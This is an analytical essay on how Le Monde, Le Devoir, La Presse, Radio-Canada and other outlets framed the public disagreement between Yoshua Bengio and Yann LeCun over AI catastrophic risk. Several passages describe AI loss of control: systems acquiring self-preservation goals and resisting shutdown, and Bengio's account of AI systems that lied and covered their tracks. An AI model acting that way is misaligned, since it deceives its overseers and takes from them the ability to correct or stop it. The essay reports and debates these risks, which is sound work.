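# How the French-language press covered the Bengio–LeCun disagreement on AI risk, 2023 to 2025

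## The two researchers, the four outlets and the public break of 2023

Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun are two of the computer scientists who made deep learning work. Deep learning means training artificial neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, and nearly all of today's AI uses it. The two men have been friends and collaborators for decades. In 2023 they began to disagree in public about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, with Bengio warning that it could and LeCun dismissing the idea.

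Bengio and LeCun both speak French, Bengio works in Montreal, and LeCun is among the best-known scientists France has produced, so the press in Quebec and France had good reason to follow their disagreement. These newsrooms may have turned AI risk as a whole into a quarrel between the two men. Checking this requires first establishing what the two said to each other, then examining what Le Monde, Le Devoir, La Presse and Radio-Canada published between 2023 and 2025.

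### The two researchers

Bengio was born in Paris in 1964 to a Sephardic Jewish family from Morocco. He moved with them to Canada and earned all his degrees at McGill University in Montreal. He has taught at the Université de Montréal since 1993. He founded Mila, Quebec's AI institute, and was its scientific director until 2025, when he launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build safer AI systems. He also co-founded the start-up Element AI in 2016 and stayed on as an adviser to ServiceNow after it bought Element AI's operations in 2020.

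LeCun was born in 1960 in the Paris suburb of Soisy-sous-Montmorency and studied in Paris, where he finished a doctorate in 1987. He then made his career in North America, first at Bell Labs and from 2003 at New York University. He joined Facebook in 2013 to run its new AI laboratory. For nearly all of 2023 to 2025 he was chief AI scientist at Meta, Facebook's parent company, which builds AI models and releases many of them openly. In November 2025 he confirmed that he was leaving to start his own company. Both he and Bengio were born in France, so calling only one of them "French-born" is a journalist's choice.

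Bengio and LeCun both worked at Bell Labs early in their careers, co-wrote a much-used 1998 paper on document recognition, and in 2013 founded one of the field's main conferences. They also jointly directed a Canadian research programme on learning in machines and brains, according to Facebook's *Turing Award presented to Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio*. The Turing Award is often likened to a Nobel Prize for computing. ACM (2019), the professional association that gives it, presented the 2018 award to the two men and Geoffrey Hinton, of Google and the University of Toronto, for making deep neural networks "a critical component of computing". Journalists often call the three the "godfathers of AI", which makes any disagreement among them look like a split at the top of the field.

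### The four outlets

Le Monde is a privately owned Paris daily with a national readership, a sizeable one abroad and an English edition. Xavier Niel, the telecoms businessman who bought into the paper in 2010, has helped to fund Kyutai, a French research laboratory that LeCun advises. This link is a reason to look carefully at how the paper treats LeCun, but it is not evidence that the paper favours him.

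The other three outlets are Canadian. Le Devoir, founded in Montreal in 1910, is a small independent daily whose readers are interested in politics and culture. La Presse, also based in Montreal, gave up print at the end of 2017 and became a non-profit the next year. Its articles are free online and reach a much broader public than Le Devoir. Radio-Canada is the French-language service of the federal public broadcaster and gets most of its funding from Parliament. Its audience is French speakers across Canada, most of them in Quebec. Bengio is a local figure for all three outlets. If they cover him far more often than LeCun, the reason may be geography more than any editorial view of AI.

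### From the pause letter to "nobody knows"

The public break began with an open letter dated 22 March, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. Bengio was first on the list of prominent signatories, and at least two colleagues from Mila also signed. According to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), Bengio admitted at a press conference that six months would not be enough to find all the solutions, "but we have to start somewhere".

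LeCun tweeted, "Nope. I did not sign this letter. I disagree with its premise." He later deleted the tweet, but Yao (2023) quotes it in *Musk, Wozniak Support Pausing the Training of 'Powerful' AI*. The Future of Life Institute admitted in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that pranksters had put false names on the list before publication, which may explain the denial, though Yao does not say whether LeCun's name was one of them. In April, he and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, argued against the pause at length on YouTube. VentureBeat reported that LeCun likened it there to "a new wave of obscurantism" and said he would regulate products but not research.

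On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the second document, a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and Bengio among the signatories, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and notes that leaders from Meta had not signed. Reporters picked up on the first day that two of the laureates had signed and the third had not. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) notes in a parenthesis that LeCun "had not signed as of Tuesday", and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), compiled from AFP, AP and Reuters copy, has a similar line.

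Three weeks later, on 22 June 2023, the two men debated the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" at the Munk Debates, a Toronto series with paying audiences. Bengio and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, spoke for it. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, spoke against. According to Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), the audience split 67% to 33% in favour of the motion before the debate and 64% to 36% afterwards. The side that gains support wins, so LeCun's team won with a three-point swing.

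I would be a mistake to lean on that result.

*Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) reports that the voting system broke down at the end of the evening and that the organisers collected the second ballot by email. Nobody outside the organising team knows how many people replied. An early count had put support for the motion at 61%. Even on the final figures, "LeCun wins the debate" and "two thirds of the audience side with Bengio" would both have been accurate headlines.

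The Canadian Press, the national news agency, used neither. Its report of the evening opened with Bengio's announcement that he would redirect his research towards safe applications or safety itself, and covered the arguments of all four speakers further down. The story, filed that night, does not mention the vote. FIPA, a privacy group in British Columbia, reposted it.

In October the argument moved to Facebook. LeCun called on the "silent majority" of AI scientists and engineers to speak up, meaning those who did not believe in extinction scenarios or who thought people could make AI safe. VentureBeat reported that more than 150 comments followed. Bengio answered that nobody yet knew how to design safe, powerful AI systems, and he compared releasing such powerful systems openly to handing out dangerous weapons. LeCun replied that researchers should design for safety instead of imagining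 disasters, that plenty of money was already going into the problem, and that the comparison with weapons was wrong because AI exists to enhance human intelligence.

The tone had sharpened by the end of the month, when LeCun accused the heads of some AI companies of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would hurt their competitors. He told Hinton on X that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" them. Bengio responded on 2 November, while governments were meeting at Bletchley Park for the first AI summit. "He doesn't know — nobody knows," he said of LeCun in Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023), adding that it was dangerous to rule out a disaster without strong evidence.

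The same interview contains a good deal of agreement. Bengio said that he and LeCun expected human-level AI on the same timescale, somewhere between a few years and a few decades, and he named the concentration of power as the second great problem after existential risk. LeCun's own idea of a catastrophe was a handful of companies controlling AI. The two had not fallen out personally either. VentureBeat noted that LeCun posted a photograph of himself with Hinton and Bengio that week, with a caption about disagreeing and staying friends. Reporters had plenty of quotable lines for a story about a feud, but such a story would have had to omit some of this.

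### A dispute in English

Almost everything in this sequence happened in English, including the letter, the one-sentence statement, the Toronto debate, the posts and the November interview. The main exception was the French press release that Mila (2023) sent out just after midnight on 29 March, with an invitation to a question session that same day. Journalists who wanted the letter in French had to ask for it. French-language newsrooms therefore had to translate the English material, rely on agency copy or go back to the two men, who could both give interviews in French.

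Reporters who rely on other outlets' coverage can repeat its mistakes. On 31 May 2023 the BBC ran a headline saying that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio denies ever saying this to the BBC or anyone else. An article in French that repeats the line is therefore better evidence of the reporter's source than of Bengio's feelings.

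### Frames, balance and two sizes of risk

In media research, framing means choosing which parts of an issue to stress, which also suggests what the problem is, who is responsible and what should be done. A conflict frame presents an issue mainly as a dispute between people or camps. The Peak, a Canadian newsletter, clearly used one when it headlined its item on the Facebook thread *The Godfathers of AI can't agree on how dangerous it is*. An article can report a disagreement without using a conflict frame if it also tells readers what the danger is supposed to be and what anyone might do about it.

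False balance means giving two sides equal standing when the evidence or expert opinion does not divide equally. The familiar example is climate reporting that sets one sceptic against one climatologist. Accusing a newspaper of false balance on AI risk is harder to justify, because it requires knowing how expert opinion divides. Three laureates, split two to one, are far too small a sample. The 350 or so signatures on the May statement show that many serious people were worried, but not what share of the field they made up, and LeCun offered his "silent majority" as a rallying cry, with no survey to support it. Von Wendt, who admits to heavy bias towards Bengio's side, complained that the Munk Debate may have looked balanced to outsiders when only one team was arguing from science. Plenty of people on LeCun's side would say that the team arguing from science was theirs.

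A catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm, such as mass deaths or the collapse of democratic institutions, whether or not humanity survives. An engineered virus that killed fifty million people would be a catastrophe even if societies slowly recovered. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future. If AI systems permanently took control of governments and economies, that would count as existential even if nobody died. Rudyard Griffiths, the Munk moderator, used much the same definition of existential risk in his interviews with the debaters for The Hub (2023), and called it a high bar.

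Bengio uses both "catastrophic" and "extinction", and the two are easy to confuse, as are his numbers. Von Wendt had to correct a table that gave Bengio's figure of 10 to 50% as the probability of an existential catastrophe, when it referred to the arrival of superhuman AI. A journalist who turns "catastrophic" into "extinction" makes a similar error, and makes Bengio easier to dismiss.

### What to ask of each article

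The first thing that matters in an article is how it introduces each man. LeCun can appear as a Turing laureate, a New York professor, a French scientist or an executive of a company with an interest in light regulation, and all four are correct. VentureBeat introduced Bengio in October 2023 as the founder of Element AI, nearly three years after the company sold its operations. The next is whether the article gives each man's reasons or only his conclusion. A reader who is given only "AI could wipe us out" and "that is science fiction" can choose between them only by temperament.

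An interview with Bengio that never mentions LeCun, however alarming, can hardly be presenting AI risk as a quarrel between the two. Other voices matter too. Mitchell argued on LeCun's side in Toronto but disagreed with him about whether superhuman AI was coming in the foreseeable future, and an article that described only two camps would leave out her position.

The last thing to look for is whether an article reports which remedies each man supports, or only that the two disagree. By the end of 2023, the proposals included a pause in training, a government-imposed moratorium, rules for products but not for research, open release of models, and a call from Bengio, Hinton and 22 others for companies and governments to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

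## Bengio's warning and LeCun's dismissal in interviews and opinion pieces

Quebec's news outlets had celebrated Bengio for years before he began to warn of catastrophe. Radio-Canada named him its scientist of the year for 2017, partly for "his initiatives that made Montréal a hub in the sector", according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio named scientist of the year by Radio-Canada* (2018). In September 2018, Le Devoir published a piece by Bengio on Montreal's future as an AI centre, one of the articles listed in Mila's *Le Devoir articles on AI* (2018). La Presse named him its personality of the week in June 2019, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio* (2019).

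Bengio used to list his press coverage on his website, and the list gives a rough measure of how much more Quebec outlets covered him than Parisian ones. From January 2017 to January 2021, it contains about twenty items from Radio-Canada, fourteen from La Presse, four from Le Devoir and three from Le Monde. He chose the items himself, and some may barely mention him, but the gap is too wide to be explained by how he kept the list.

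Some of these headlines were negative. In autumn 2017, La Presse and Radio-Canada ran items on "robots tueurs" (killer robots), the autonomous weapons that Bengio wanted a treaty to ban. In May 2020, when he was promoting COVI, a contact-tracing app for Covid-19, Radio-Canada published one item on AI as a "menace à la vie privée" (threat to privacy) and another the next day in which Bengio "défend" (defends) the app. He received awkward coverage despite his local fame, and people in Quebec had heard him warn about AI well before 2023, when he began describing a larger danger.

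On 20 March 2023, two days before the date on the pause letter, which listed him as its first signatory, Bengio discussed AI regulation at Mila with Kate Crawford, a scholar who studies the labour and raw materials that AI consumes. The occasion was a book on AI governance by Mila and UNESCO. Le Devoir covered the discussion, according to *for a socially beneficial and responsible development of AI*, a set of notes on the conversation. Crawford objected that a very small number of unelected people were making the decisions about these systems. Bengio answered, as reported in Mila's *Yoshua Bengio and Kate Crawford discuss the urgent need to regulate AI*, that "powerful tools lead to concentration of power" and that democratic institutions would have to change.

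### Bengio's argument

Bengio kept to this wider range of worries after the letter. In May 2023 he told the Financial Times of a "danger to political systems, to democracy, to the very nature of truth". *Yoshua Bengio urges governments to move fast on AI* (Snyder, 2023) summarised these remarks for Canadian business readers. He signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in the same month. A year later, University Affairs' *'We haven't yet had an AI Hiroshima'* (2024) listed his concerns as including deepfakes, fraud, surveillance, systemic discrimination and loss of control of AI systems.

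He set out the case for the worst outcomes most exactly on his own website. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, divides the question into four events and asks readers to put a probability on each:

- A: AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe arrives.
- B: someone, somewhere, deliberately tells such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: someone instructs it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong goal of preserving itself.
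- D: existing defences protect us anyway.

Either B (misuse) or C (loss of control) is enough, so the chance of catastrophe is the chance of A, times the chance of B or C given A, times the chance that D fails. For example, with made-up numbers, a reader who puts the chance of A at 50%, the chance of B or C given A at 50%, and the chance that the defences (D) hold at 80% gets a 5% chance of catastrophe. Someone who thinks Bengio is wrong has to say which number is wrong, which is a much more useful debate than whether he is a pessimist.

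Bengio's estimates for B, C and D also assume "no structural and relevant regulatory change in our society". He is describing what happens if governments do nothing, in order to persuade them to act. A journalist who reports the danger but omits this assumption presents his case for binding rules as an unconditional prediction.

Bengio mostly says that nobody knows how likely these outcomes are. Lowey (2024) reported in *AI development is like speeding in a car* that Bengio, at a Montreal conference in October 2024, compared AI development to driving on a mountain road in fog, where there may or may not be a cliff ahead. In a 2025 interview that Fortune covered, he said that nobody should accept even a 1% chance of extinction, or of a lesser catastrophe such as the destruction of democracies. He calls both outcomes "catastrophic" but keeps them separate, a distinction that headlines tend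 to lose.

The 1% argument is weaker than it sounds. Many imaginable disasters would be intolerable at a 1% chance, but nobody proposes to reorganise an industry around each of them, because nobody has a good reason to think the chance is that high. Bengio needs the four steps to show that 1% is a sensible minimum estimate and not just a number that sounds modest. The fog analogy doesn't settle the matter either. Fog is a good reason to slow down if there is some evidence of cliffs nearby, and LeCun's position is that there isn't any.

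In June 2025 Bengio announced LawZero, a non-profit, as a way "to prioritize safety over commercial imperatives", in a post that RSS Parrot's *Yoshua Bengio* feed copied. The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* reports that LawZero has $30 million in initial funding and aims to build "non-agentic" AI, meaning systems that do not pursue goals by acting in the world. Bengio hopes that such a system could also help to keep other companies' AI safe. A non-agentic design directly addresses step C, since an AI without goals of its own has no reason to protect itself. It does much less about step B, because a person with bad intentions can supply the goals. LawZero also gives Bengio an interest in the debate, because he now raises money based on the danger he describes. A newspaper that mentions LeCun's employer ought to mention that too, even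 if a non-profit is a much smaller interest than a company the size of Meta.

### The Le Monde tribune of November 2023

On 27 November 2023, Le Monde published a tribune, an opinion piece by outside contributors, signed by fourteen specialists including Bengio. It is the clearest statement in any of the four outlets of what he wanted from governments.

Their subject was the European Union's AI regulation, then in its last weeks of negotiation. The European Commission had drafted it in 2021, before ChatGPT, and had sorted AI systems by use, with the heaviest duties on uses such as recruitment or credit scoring. This scheme did not suit foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data. Many other products are built on a foundation model, so it has no single use to classify. The European Parliament wanted to put legal duties on the makers of these models. In November the French,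 German and Italian governments opposed this and proposed that the makers follow codes of conduct instead.

The signatories asked for binding obligations. Who must fix a flaw depends on whether the law covers foundation models or only finished products. If a model readily produces convincing fraudulent messages and two hundred small firms build customer-service tools on it, a law covering only finished products makes each firm answerable for a weakness that it did not create and probably cannot inspect. Under a law that covers the model, the company that trained it has to deal with the problem once. The three governments, however, feared that heavy duties would fall on Europe's own young AI companies before they could compete with the Americans.

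The dangers described in the opinion piece are disinformation, fraud, cybersecurity accidents and threats to democracy. It does not mention extinction or LeCun, and the opponents in it are three governments.

The tribune shows that Bengio's policy did not depend on the risk of human extinction. His central demand in it, law in place of voluntary promises, rests entirely on harms that most people already recognise, and a reader who finds talk of extinction absurd could agree with the whole text. It may leave out extinction because fourteen people had to agree on the wording and they did not want to put off negotiators in the final weeks. Bengio had not changed his mind about the risk. Earlier that same month, he had told Business Insider that it was dangerous to rule out a disaster.

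The tribune is also weak evidence about Le Monde. Le Monde was willing to give this side of the argument a platform but did not choose the tribune's words, and a single tribune cannot show how the paper's reporters framed AI risk.

LeCun's absence is a little misleading, because the dispute concerned his own position. He had said in April that he would regulate products and leave research alone. His employer, Meta, makes foundation models, so the duties that the signatories wanted would have applied to it. The two men disagreed about a specific law, and Le Monde's readers could follow that disagreement without hearing that a feud existed. The signatories got much of what they wanted on 8 December, when the negotiators agreed on binding duties for the makers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most powerful models.

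### LeCun's argument

LeCun is best known in the debate for the adjectives he uses to dismiss the risk. The June 2023 headline of *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) quotes him calling an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", and the introduction to an interview that TIME conducted in January 2024 uses "preposterous". These words are excellent for headlines but serve him poorly, because they leave out his reasons.

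LeCun starts from what current systems lack. Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, learn by predicting the next piece of text. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he admitted that their abilities had surprised him along with everyone else, but he denied that making them bigger and training them on more data would lead to human intelligence. He thinks they know too little about the physical world and cannot plan properly. If he is right, better chatbots are not evidence that superhuman AI is getting closer.

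That claim has since become harder to defend. In November 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open problem in mathematics for over a century and a half. LeCun was unmoved. *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports his joke that an AI that still cannot drive is "une drôle de superintelligence" (a funny sort of superintelligence). He may still be right that something is missing, but a newspaper reader who heard in 2023 that these systems were a dead end would not have expected them to come close to proving the Riemann hypothesis. It is also not obvious that an AI has to be able to drive before it can do damage, since most of what the Le Monde signatories feared can be done through a computer.

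A bigger problem with using this argument to dismiss the risk is that LeCun never said human-level AI was impossible. He said only that it needed a different design, and according to Bengio, the two expected it on much the same timescale. The limits of language models therefore don't show that later systems will be safe. To argue that, LeCun needs two further claims.

LeCun gives two reasons for dismissing the risk. The first is that intelligence does not by itself create a wish to dominate. Humans want status and control because they evolved as social animals, and he sees no reason to expect a machine without that history to want power. The second is that nobody has to build an unsafe design, because engineers choose what a system is for and can give it limits, as they put brakes on a car.

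The first of these is right, I think most people on Bengio's side would agree, but it misses their main worry.

A machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it doesn't want power for its own sake, because being switched off would stop it from reaching that goal. This is what Bengio means by "preservation goals". The second claim is stronger, but it has to hold for every developer, because Bengio's step C requires only one person to give one careless instruction to a powerful enough system.

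LeCun's remaining argument is about who gains from the fear. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he described a future in which a few companies with proprietary systems control everything people read and hear. In September 2023 he argued to the US Senate for the free exchange of research, open source code and trained models, according to NYU's *Testimony at the U.S. Senate*. If rules make it expensive or illegal to release a model openly, they drive out universities and start-ups and leave the firms that already have large legal departments. Bengio also takes this danger seriously, as his answer to Crawford shows.

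Bengio and LeCun disagree about how openness affects the other risks. On the podcast, LeCun agreed with Fridman that people are fundamentally good, and added that many "doomers" are doomers because they don't believe this. That is an odd reply to Bengio, whose step B holds even if nearly everyone is good. LeCun could make his point better through step D, since if capable AI is widely available, the many people defending against an attack have it too. Evidence could help to answer whether defenders or attackers gain more from open models, which is a more useful question for an interviewer than whether the world is going to end.

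### Employers, nationality and hard questions

English-language outlets usually introduced LeCun by his job. TIME and Fridman both call him Meta's chief AI scientist before anything else, but a job title alone does not present his employment as an interest. Gizmodo's *Meta's Chief AI Guy Says Don't Regulate Us* went further. Its headline groups LeCun and Meta together as "us", and its text accuses him of ignoring the disruption AI had already caused. The article is blunt and not entirely fair to LeCun, who had been defending open research on principle, but it makes clear that his employer had a stake in the debate.

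It is unclear whether Le Monde made this equally plain. The tribune doesn't settle the question because LeCun isn't in it, and American interviews reveal little about how a Paris daily works. The evidence would have to come from Le Monde's own interviews, if anyone asked LeCun what Meta stood to lose from rules on foundation models. Without it, the idea that Le Monde indulged LeCun as a French star and the Quebec press indulged Bengio as a local one is only a guess.

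LeCun announced in November 2025 that he would leave Meta. He became executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs and kept his chair at New York University (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). In an online interview from his Paris apartment, he told MIT Technology Review about the new company and why he thought the industry was chasing the wrong ideas. The interviewer connected his exit with Meta's struggles over its open model, Llama, and with turmoil inside the company, so the story is mainly about technical strategy and corporate trouble, with AI risk in the background. The new company also gives LeCun a new financial interest in criticizing language models, because it is founded on an alternative to them and does better if investors believe they are a dead end.

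A year later LeCun was still making the argument about openness. Le Monde Informatique, a trade publication separate from the daily Le Monde, reports in *Yann LeCun accuse le patron d’Anthropic de vouloir freiner les modèles d’IA* (2026) that he accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of "obscurantisme médiéval" (medieval obscurantism) for exaggerating the dangers of open models. The article introduces LeCun as an AI pioneer, a professor and a co-founder of AMI. It also gives Amodei's position that the most powerful systems needed safety checks and that open models should stay legal.

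Newsrooms also describe Bengio's nationality differently. When Agence France-Presse interviewed him in Montreal in September 2026, it called him a "chercheur canadien" (Canadian researcher) in a photo caption, though he was born in Paris. Boursorama published the interview as *"On perd le contrôle", met en garde le pionnier de l'IA* (2026), with his starkest line, "we are losing control", in the headline and his call for international safeguards in the summary below.

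That same week, Bengio was a guest on *Tout le monde en parle*, Radio-Canada's Sunday talk show, where he had also appeared in 2017 and 2020. The host asked whether we were witnessing the "IA-pocalypse", a pun on the French abbreviation for AI. *Un invité de «Tout le monde en parle» tient un discours inquiétant* (Lepage-Boily, 2026) recounts that Bengio hesitated, said "Peut-être" (maybe), and added that people needed to deal with the problem and understand it better. He then described AI systems that had lied and covered their tracks, and raised the possibility of AI designing viruses.

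## Summit coverage, and whether the debate was really told as a quarrel

The AI summits gave Bengio a second public role, as chair of an international scientific report on AI safety. Governments announced the report, inspired by those of the UN's climate panel, at the first summit, held at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) credits the work to him and 96 experts nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. From then on, journalists could quote him as a worried scientist or as the chair of an intergovernmental report. Quoting him as chair makes his claims sound much harder to dispute, and can hide the fact that he also has his own opinions.

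An interim version of Bengio's report was on the agenda at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The Logic, a Canadian business news site, covered it in *Bengio's landmark report clocks pace of AI advances*. Bengio hoped the next edition would include more of the scientific literature, along with submissions from companies and civil society. The conflict in the article was inside OpenAI, which was dissolving its "superalignment" team, the group responsible for the safety of future models.

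### Paris, February 2025

Bengio's team published the full report on 29 January 2025, twelve days before heads of state and government met in Paris. Scientists gathered first, on 6 and 7 February, and Agence France-Presse (AFP) covered the opening day in at least two dispatches.

*International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025), a dispatch carried by Free Malaysia Today, opens with Bengio, who was presenting the report. He warned that the "frantic race" among technology companies, which China's low-cost DeepSeek model had intensified, could have harmful effects. The headline attributes the warning about control to the report, while the opening sentence attributes the warning about the race to Bengio. A reader in a hurry would take both as findings of the whole panel.

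The other dispatch, which Pakistan's Dawn ran as *Scientists' conference kicks off global AI summit in Paris* (2025), said the French government hoped to use the week to keep France and Europe in the AI race, interest citizens in everyday uses, and promote AI that was ethical, accessible and frugal. AFP introduced LeCun, who was among the scientists present, as "AI chief for Facebook owner Meta". This made him the representative of an American company, though he could easily have been presented as the voice of French, open AI.

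The first dispatch presented the summit as opening with a warning, and the second as opening with French industrial ambition. When an editor ran only one of them, that choice probably shaped readers' impressions more than anything Bengio and LeCun said about each other.

Bengio and LeCun do not seem to have used the summit to argue. An attendee's Chinese-language account, 科技世代千高原's *人工智能行动峰会巴黎理工分会场*, describes both of their talks at the École polytechnique, outside Paris. LeCun spoke about machine intelligence that goes beyond predicting the next word, and Bengio about putting safety first in the next generation of systems. The attendee admired both talks and treated them as complementary. The account is gushing and second-hand, so it is weak evidence, but the two subjects fit what each man was working on.

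French writers also used the summit to discuss things that had little to do with either man. Before it opened, the journalists Rodier and Thomas wrote about work, recalling that after the launch of ChatGPT, Goldman Sachs had estimated that AI could destroy 300 million jobs, and that the mood had then been one of "catastrophisme" about unemployment. In *Sommet IA : la nécessaire sécession européenne à base de sémantique*, an essay for the French online journal of ideas AOC, the sociologist Dominique Boullier (2025) wanted Europe to break away from opaque, purely probabilistic AI and build systems whose meanings people could control. He considers large language models a passing moment in the history of AI, which is close to LeCun's view, and defends a European civilisation of law and democratic debate, which is close to what Bengio asked of the EU.

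This evidence is too limited to show how Le Monde, Le Devoir, La Presse and Radio-Canada covered the three summits. An outlet can run an AFP dispatch, rewrite it or send its own reporter, and the resulting coverage can differ greatly.

### Thirteen articles that name both men

Thirteen articles and commentaries from May 2023 to September 2026 give a rough idea of what writers do when they name both men.

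Seven of the pieces set Bengio and LeCun against each other. The Canadian Press did so in its report of the Munk Debate in Toronto, though it gave all four speakers room. The Logic's *Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity?* also used the debate, but went on to other Canadian AI leaders, many of whom found the threat outlandish. Four more came from the pair's argument on Facebook that October and its continuation on X: The Peak's item on the AI godfathers who could not agree, VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio clash* and *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate*, and the interview in which Bengio told Business Insider that "nobody knows". The seventh came much later. In *Safety vs Innovation?*, Daou (2026), who directs the higher-education ethics organisation Globethics, found the exchange between the two compelling for "their divergence" rather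 than their agreement.

Two May 2023 news reports, from The New York Times and DW, contrast Bengio and LeCun only in passing, by noting that LeCun had not signed the statement on extinction.

Dawn's *Canadian research hub spearheads global AI ethics debate*, an AFP feature on Montreal, mentions LeCun only in passing, as a co-winner of Bengio's Turing Award. So does *IA : "on perd le contrôle* (2026), a short French dispatch printed in the Haitian daily Le Nouvelliste.

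The last two, the Chinese account of the Paris talks and GZERO Media's *AI's existential risks*, compare the men without presenting them as opponents. In the GZERO piece, a podcast host reports what Bengio thinks of the supposed split.

Seven of the thirteen pieces tell a story of two opponents, and three of those seven give other people a substantial part in it. This is weak support for the claim that the French-language press turned AI risk into a quarrel, because eleven of the thirteen are in English and one is in Chinese. The only one in French, the dispatch in Le Nouvelliste, does not present the two men as opponents. None comes from Le Monde, Le Devoir, La Presse or Radio-Canada.

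The count is also biased towards quarrels. A search for articles about Bengio and LeCun first turns up those with both names in the headline, and editors put both names in a headline when the two men disagree. A fair test would start from every article on AI risk that the four outlets published from 2023 to 2025, including those that name only one of the men or neither. If Le Devoir ran two hundred such articles and six of them pitted Bengio against LeCun, those six would be easy to find but would be weak evidence of how the paper covered AI risk overall.

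Two items bear directly on the four outlets, and neither supports the claim that the debate was told as a quarrel. The op-ed that Bengio and thirteen others signed in Le Monde in November 2023 opposed three governments. When Bengio appeared on Radio-Canada's *Tout le monde en parle* in September 2026, the host asked him about an "IA-pocalypse". According to Lepage-Boily, the host wanted to know whether Bengio agreed with a former Anthropic employee who had said that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two items are too few for a verdict, though, especially as one is an opinion piece and the other falls outside the period.

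### What a duel is good for

A newsroom that told the story through Bengio and LeCun would have had decent reasons. They disagreed repeatedly and by name, both had the standing to be taken seriously, and a reader who has never heard of a neural network can follow a falling-out between two old friends.

Pairing the two men can also bring out the central question faster than a panel of ten. In Toronto, LeCun said that AI would not cause extinction "because we will find ways to make it safe", as people had with other technologies. Bengio's reply to that kind of statement was that nobody knows. Together, the remarks show that LeCun is predicting that engineers will succeed, while Bengio is asking what happens if they don't succeed in time. A good interviewer could ask LeCun which other technologies he has in mind and how many people died before those became safe, and ask Bengio how much evidence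 he would need before he accepted that a system was safe enough.

Many articles report only the clash. Business Insider called LeCun a "storied French computer scientist" and Bengio a "Canadian computer scientist", although both were born in France. These descriptions add some national colour but don't help readers judge whether a machine might resist being switched off.

### People the duel leaves out

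Bengio has said that the split is overplayed. The GZERO Media host who interviewed him for the podcast *Machines Like Us* got the impression that he and LeCun differ on timing. That seems to conflict with Bengio's remark to Business Insider that they expected human-level AI on much the same timescale. He may have changed his mind, or he may have meant that they disagree about when the danger begins rather than when human-level AI arrives.

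Even if Bengio and LeCun disagreed only about timing, the disagreement would still be substantial. Governments can wait to see what dangerous systems look like before writing rules if those systems are thirty years away, but not if they are five years away. Bengio also has a reason to play down the split, since a call for caution is more persuasive when scientists appear to agree on it.

Hinton also complicates the story of a quarrel between two men. He shared the Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, signed the extinction statement with Bengio, and argued with LeCun directly on X. An article that leaves him out makes LeCun look less isolated among the three than he was. An article that includes him still describes a conflict, but with Hinton and Bengio on one side and LeCun on the other.

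In May 2023, before the Munk Debate, the French magazine Le Point had LeCun debate an opponent other than Bengio, Yuval Noah Harari, the Israeli historian who wrote *Sapiens*. A French editor who wanted someone worried about AI to oppose LeCun evidently did not need a French-speaking computer scientist. In Canada, The Logic found many people in Bengio's own industry who agreed with LeCun, so the disagreement can't be summarized as one between a worried Quebec and an unconcerned France either.

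The more serious objection to telling the debate as a duel is that it leaves out everyone who thinks the two men are arguing about the wrong thing. Noyon (2026) describes this third position for French readers in *Une pause IA entre quoi et quoi ?*. People who hold it say that definitions of superintelligence are vague and that talk of the end of the world distracts from a financial bubble, the deskilling of work, the further concentration of wealth, the carbon footprint of data centres and the military use of AI. Neither Bengio nor LeCun can represent this view, because both think human-level AI is coming and matters enormously.

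In Quebec, social scientists studied the range of positions more systematically. *Sciences et dissonances*, by Jonathan Roberge's Canadian team in the international project Shaping AI, examines how AI researchers across Canada talked about their field from 2012 to 2023. Its subtitle refers to their "discours multiples" (multiple discourses). Because the period starts more than a decade before the pause letter, the study helps correct the idea that the argument began with Bengio and LeCun's disagreement.

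Bengio's supporters can fairly reply to these critics that a concern about wages does not make a concern about engineered viruses false, and that a newspaper can cover both. Noyon partly concedes this. He compares the argument to the one over climate change about ten years ago, when people who warned of a "hothouse" planet were accused of dramatising, and recalls that the idea of sudden catastrophe never quite went away. After joking with sceptical colleagues about the odds of everyone dying before 2030, he began to wonder whether their scepticism was justified.

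### One against one

Presenting one scientist against another suggests that experts are evenly divided. The International AI Safety Report might seem to show that they are not. If Bengio speaks for 96 experts, a newspaper that gives LeCun equal space appears to create a false balance.

Bengio does not always speak for the 96 experts who worked on the AI safety report he chaired. Governments and international bodies nominated them to assess the evidence on AI safety. They did not vote on whether AI will cause human extinction, so taking part does not commit them to Bengio's view on that question. A reporter at the Paris summit could fairly have given the report more weight than a remark by LeCun, while treating Bengio's own remarks as equal to LeCun's.

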